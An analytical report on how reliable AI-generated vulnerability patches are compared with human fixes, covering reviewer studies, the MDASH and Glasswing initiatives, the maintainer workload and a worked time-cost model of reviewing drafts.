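In research studies, human reviewers often catch bad patches that the tests miss. Team Atlanta's members read patches that had passed every automatic check and judged between about 20% and 40% of them wrong, depending on the agent. But they were reading specifically to find mistakes, which a busy volunteer maintainer may not have time to do. There is much less evidence on how well ordinary developers judge patches.

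### An experiment with only a pilot so far

In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether developers repair vulnerabilities better with or without an AI assistant. They have published the design and a small pilot, but no main results yet.

Each participant gets a Python file from a real project and a description of what the code should do, which doesn't reveal the flaw's type or location. Participants repair some files with a chatbot's help and others without it, and may search the web in both cases. They can run visible tests, including security tests for one exploit, as often as they like. When they submit, hidden "ghost tests" try other exploits for the same flaw. The researchers call a patch a "fake fix" if it passes the functional tests but fails any of the security tests. They expect participants to work faster with the chatbot but submit more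 fake fixes.

In the pilot, eight PhD students had 20 minutes for each repair. The only assistant was GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model.

| | Without AI | With GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Passed the functional tests | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Passed the functional and all security tests | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Fake fixes | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Ran out of time | 5 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

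Both fake fixes came from the group without AI, contrary to what the researchers expected, but two cases are too few to mean much. If the two were spread at random among the 32 submissions, this would happen about 24% of the time. Most failures in both groups came from running out of time, so the main study will allow 30 minutes.

More worryingly, the students told the researchers that they understood little about the vulnerabilities or the database systems involved, so they relied on the assistant and hardly checked its answers.

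The main study is meant to recruit 60 freelance developers, who will choose between GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Even a clear result would apply to people working with a small model in a chat window, not to people judging a finished patch from a strong agent.

Biolo and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Serafini, Yardim and Naiakshina gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT manipulated to recommend MD5, an outdated hash function. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts stopped people from relying on it too much. Steenhoek and colleagues watched 17 professional developers use an AI plug-in on production code, and only 25% of its fixes were useful without significant problems. These developers evidently didn't accept whatever the tool produced. They may have been more critical because they knew the code, but the studies differ in too many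 other ways to be sure.

Planted code is probably harder for reviewers, as the near-guesswork results in Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues' file-spotting test suggest.

### How often are human fixes wrong?

A 30% failure rate for AI patches is hard to judge without a human rate for comparison. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) provides the best-known one. The paper sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the fixes were wrong and had affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, 39% were wrong.

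These are minimum figures, because they exclude bad fixes that never caused anyone trouble or that nobody traced back to their cause. Team Atlanta's reviewers, by contrast, looked for mistakes in every patch. An equally close reading of the operating-system fixes would presumably have found a higher human error rate, so the real gap between people and agents may be smaller than the two sets of numbers suggest. The comparison is also loose because Yin and colleagues studied bugs of all kinds, not just security flaws, and the fixes they studied are now at least 15 years old.

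According to that study, wrong fixes usually happened because the developers and reviewers didn't know enough about the code involved, and 27% of the wrong fixes came from developers who had never touched the affected files. An AI agent is nearly always new to the code, and so is a reviewer from outside the project.

Repairing one regression can also cause another. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines such cases.

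Newer evidence on security fixes is less complete. In the P2Patch tests, the official fixes for 40 vulnerabilities missed some exploits. This shows that incomplete human fixes aren't rare, but it doesn't give an error rate.

### The disputed patches

According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, maintainers who join the program first discuss their needs with the engineers, who then check the findings and develop or refine the patches. Trail of Bits offers each selected project a full week of an engineer's time. Because a specialist has worked on these patches, they are a poor guide to what a model produces on its own.

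In the first week, maintainers merged 37 of the 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). According to Trail of Bits, many of the 64 weren't security repairs. These others included new tests, a security scanner for python.org's build process, and features for the cryptography project RustCrypto. The engineers also filed 51 issues, and 19 of those had been closed with a fix.

Some maintainers preferred to write the fixes themselves. The engineers privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers. One flaw let a cookie apply to more sites than it should after a program saved and reloaded it. The aiohttp maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours, so this case isn't evidence about AI patching, but it shows how quickly people who know the code can act on a good report.

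Mierczuk and colleagues started a dispute over the initiative's patches. It centres on the one that freenginx's maintainers rejected. The rejection doesn't show that the patch was wrong, since maintainers also turn down working patches over style or design. Writing on flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer reports a crash in the maintainers' own version, but that doesn't make the rejected patch correct.

Ottenheimer pairs this case with the kernel maintainers' faulty first fix for Copy Fail, but Linux isn't among the Patch the Planet participants that Trail of Bits names. He cites the faulty Linux commit (a664bf3d) and the one that corrected it (31d00156), so anyone can compare them. He cites no commits for freenginx, so that claim rests on his account for now. If he is right about both, the people who know the code best missed both mistakes.

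### What happens when the fixes reach maintainers

Maintainers have far more to review than they used to. In March 2026, the chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a popular project would normally get two or three bug reports a week. Some were now getting hundreds at once, often from people who couldn't answer questions about them (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites 88,601 new CVE entries by 29 October 2026, up 125.3% on the same date in 2025, and notes that most people handling open-source reports are unpaid.

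GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tried to relieve this in a pilot called Codename MDASH, which sent maintainers fewer reports and attached suggested fixes. The companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects, including the web framework Express, the image tool ImageMagick and the networking library Netty (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

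Most of the reduction took human work. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the projects and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a fix, spending about two days on each project.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. The other 44 weren't necessarily rejected, as the pilot was recent and some repairs take time. It's unclear how many of the 55 fixes followed the researchers' suggestions and how many the maintainers wrote from scratch.

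"Fixed" here means that the maintainers consider the matter closed. Nobody has reported attacking the 55 fixes again or comparing the old and new behaviour, as the stricter studies did, so the number of merged patches can't be treated as the number of correct ones. As an illustration, if these fixes were wrong as often as the operating-system fixes in Yin and colleagues' sample, between 8 and 13 of them would be faulty.

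Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives maintainers access to models such as Claude Mythos Preview. It found many vulnerabilities, but Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026) reported that "almost none of them has been patched". The security expert Bruce Schneier found the data odd and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. The low patch count could mean that maintainers lacked time, that the findings were too recent, or that many were less serious than they seemed. Because most of the patches didn't exist yet, the count isn't evidence that they were bad.

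The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, was sceptical at first but later called some AI-generated patches "pretty good". This is one second-hand remark in an announcement that promotes the project, though Kroah-Hartman reviews a great many patches and is not known for flattery.

Anthropic has since taken an approach similar to GitHub's. Its free scanner for open-source projects sends a proposed fix with each report, according to Gooding (2026) in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*.

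### Does reviewing a patch cost as much as writing one?

Sending fixes helps only if checking one takes less work than writing one. Mierczuk and colleagues doubt that it does for complex flaws. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, they argue that anyone who understands a flaw well enough to be sure a patch is right could usually have written a correct patch already. Reviewers would then spend most of their time rejecting what the paper calls "an avalanche of unnecessary code".

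The maintainers' accounts don't settle whether draft patches help. A Netty maintainer in the GitHub pilot said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repairs depend on maintainers' limited time, which suggests that a draft would help. But an ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, 200 reports would take two and a half to five weeks of full-time work, with or without patches attached. The aiohttp maintainers, who already understood their code, needed only hours for eight fixes.

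Arithmetic shows where the disagreement lies. Let *W* be the time to write a patch, *R* the time to review a draft, and *q* the share of drafts that are good. Assume for now that the reviewer always judges correctly.

If the reviewer has to start from scratch after rejecting a draft, the average time is *R* + (1 − *q*)*W*, which is less than *W* only if *q* is greater than *R*/*W*. But a reviewer learns something about the flaw by working out why a draft is wrong. If all of that work carries over, the average time is *qR* + (1 − *q*)*W*, which is less than *W* whenever reviewing is quicker than writing.

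Suppose writing a patch takes four hours and reviewing one takes an hour and a half. The table uses two rates from earlier studies: 1Password's 26% average for complex flaws, and the roughly 80% of passing patches that were correct in Team Atlanta's best configuration.

| Share of drafts that are good | Average time if no review work carries over | Average time if all of it does |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours |
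| 80% | 2.3 hours | 2.0 hours |

At an 80% success rate, the draft saves a lot of time either way, but at 26% it may save or waste a little. If Mierczuk and colleagues are right that reviewing takes as long as writing, drafts don't save time at any success rate.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and when fewer of the drafts they see are good, a larger share of the patches they accept will be faulty. If a reviewer accepts every good patch and catches 90% of the bad ones, then from 100 drafts of which 26 are good, the reviewer would accept those 26 and about 7 bad ones, so roughly one accepted patch in five would be faulty. If 80 of the drafts were good, the same reviewer would accept only 2 bad ones, or about one accepted patch in 40. This is a good reason to run every automatic check before asking anyone to read a patch, even though those checks miss a lot.

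AI drafts are easiest to justify when the fix is simple and local. Wheeler notes that many vulnerabilities can be fixed by changing one line or a few adjacent lines, and that AI can be especially good at these fixes once someone tells it what to fix. For the unsafe YAML loading in VulnRepairEval, for example, the reviewer mainly has to check whether the program relies on anything the safe replacement can't load. That takes much less work than figuring out how a compiler packs its arguments.

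However, a short patch doesn't always mean the flaw is simple. The type check that an agent added to mruby's virtual machine was also small and local, and a reviewer who read only the changed lines would probably approve it.
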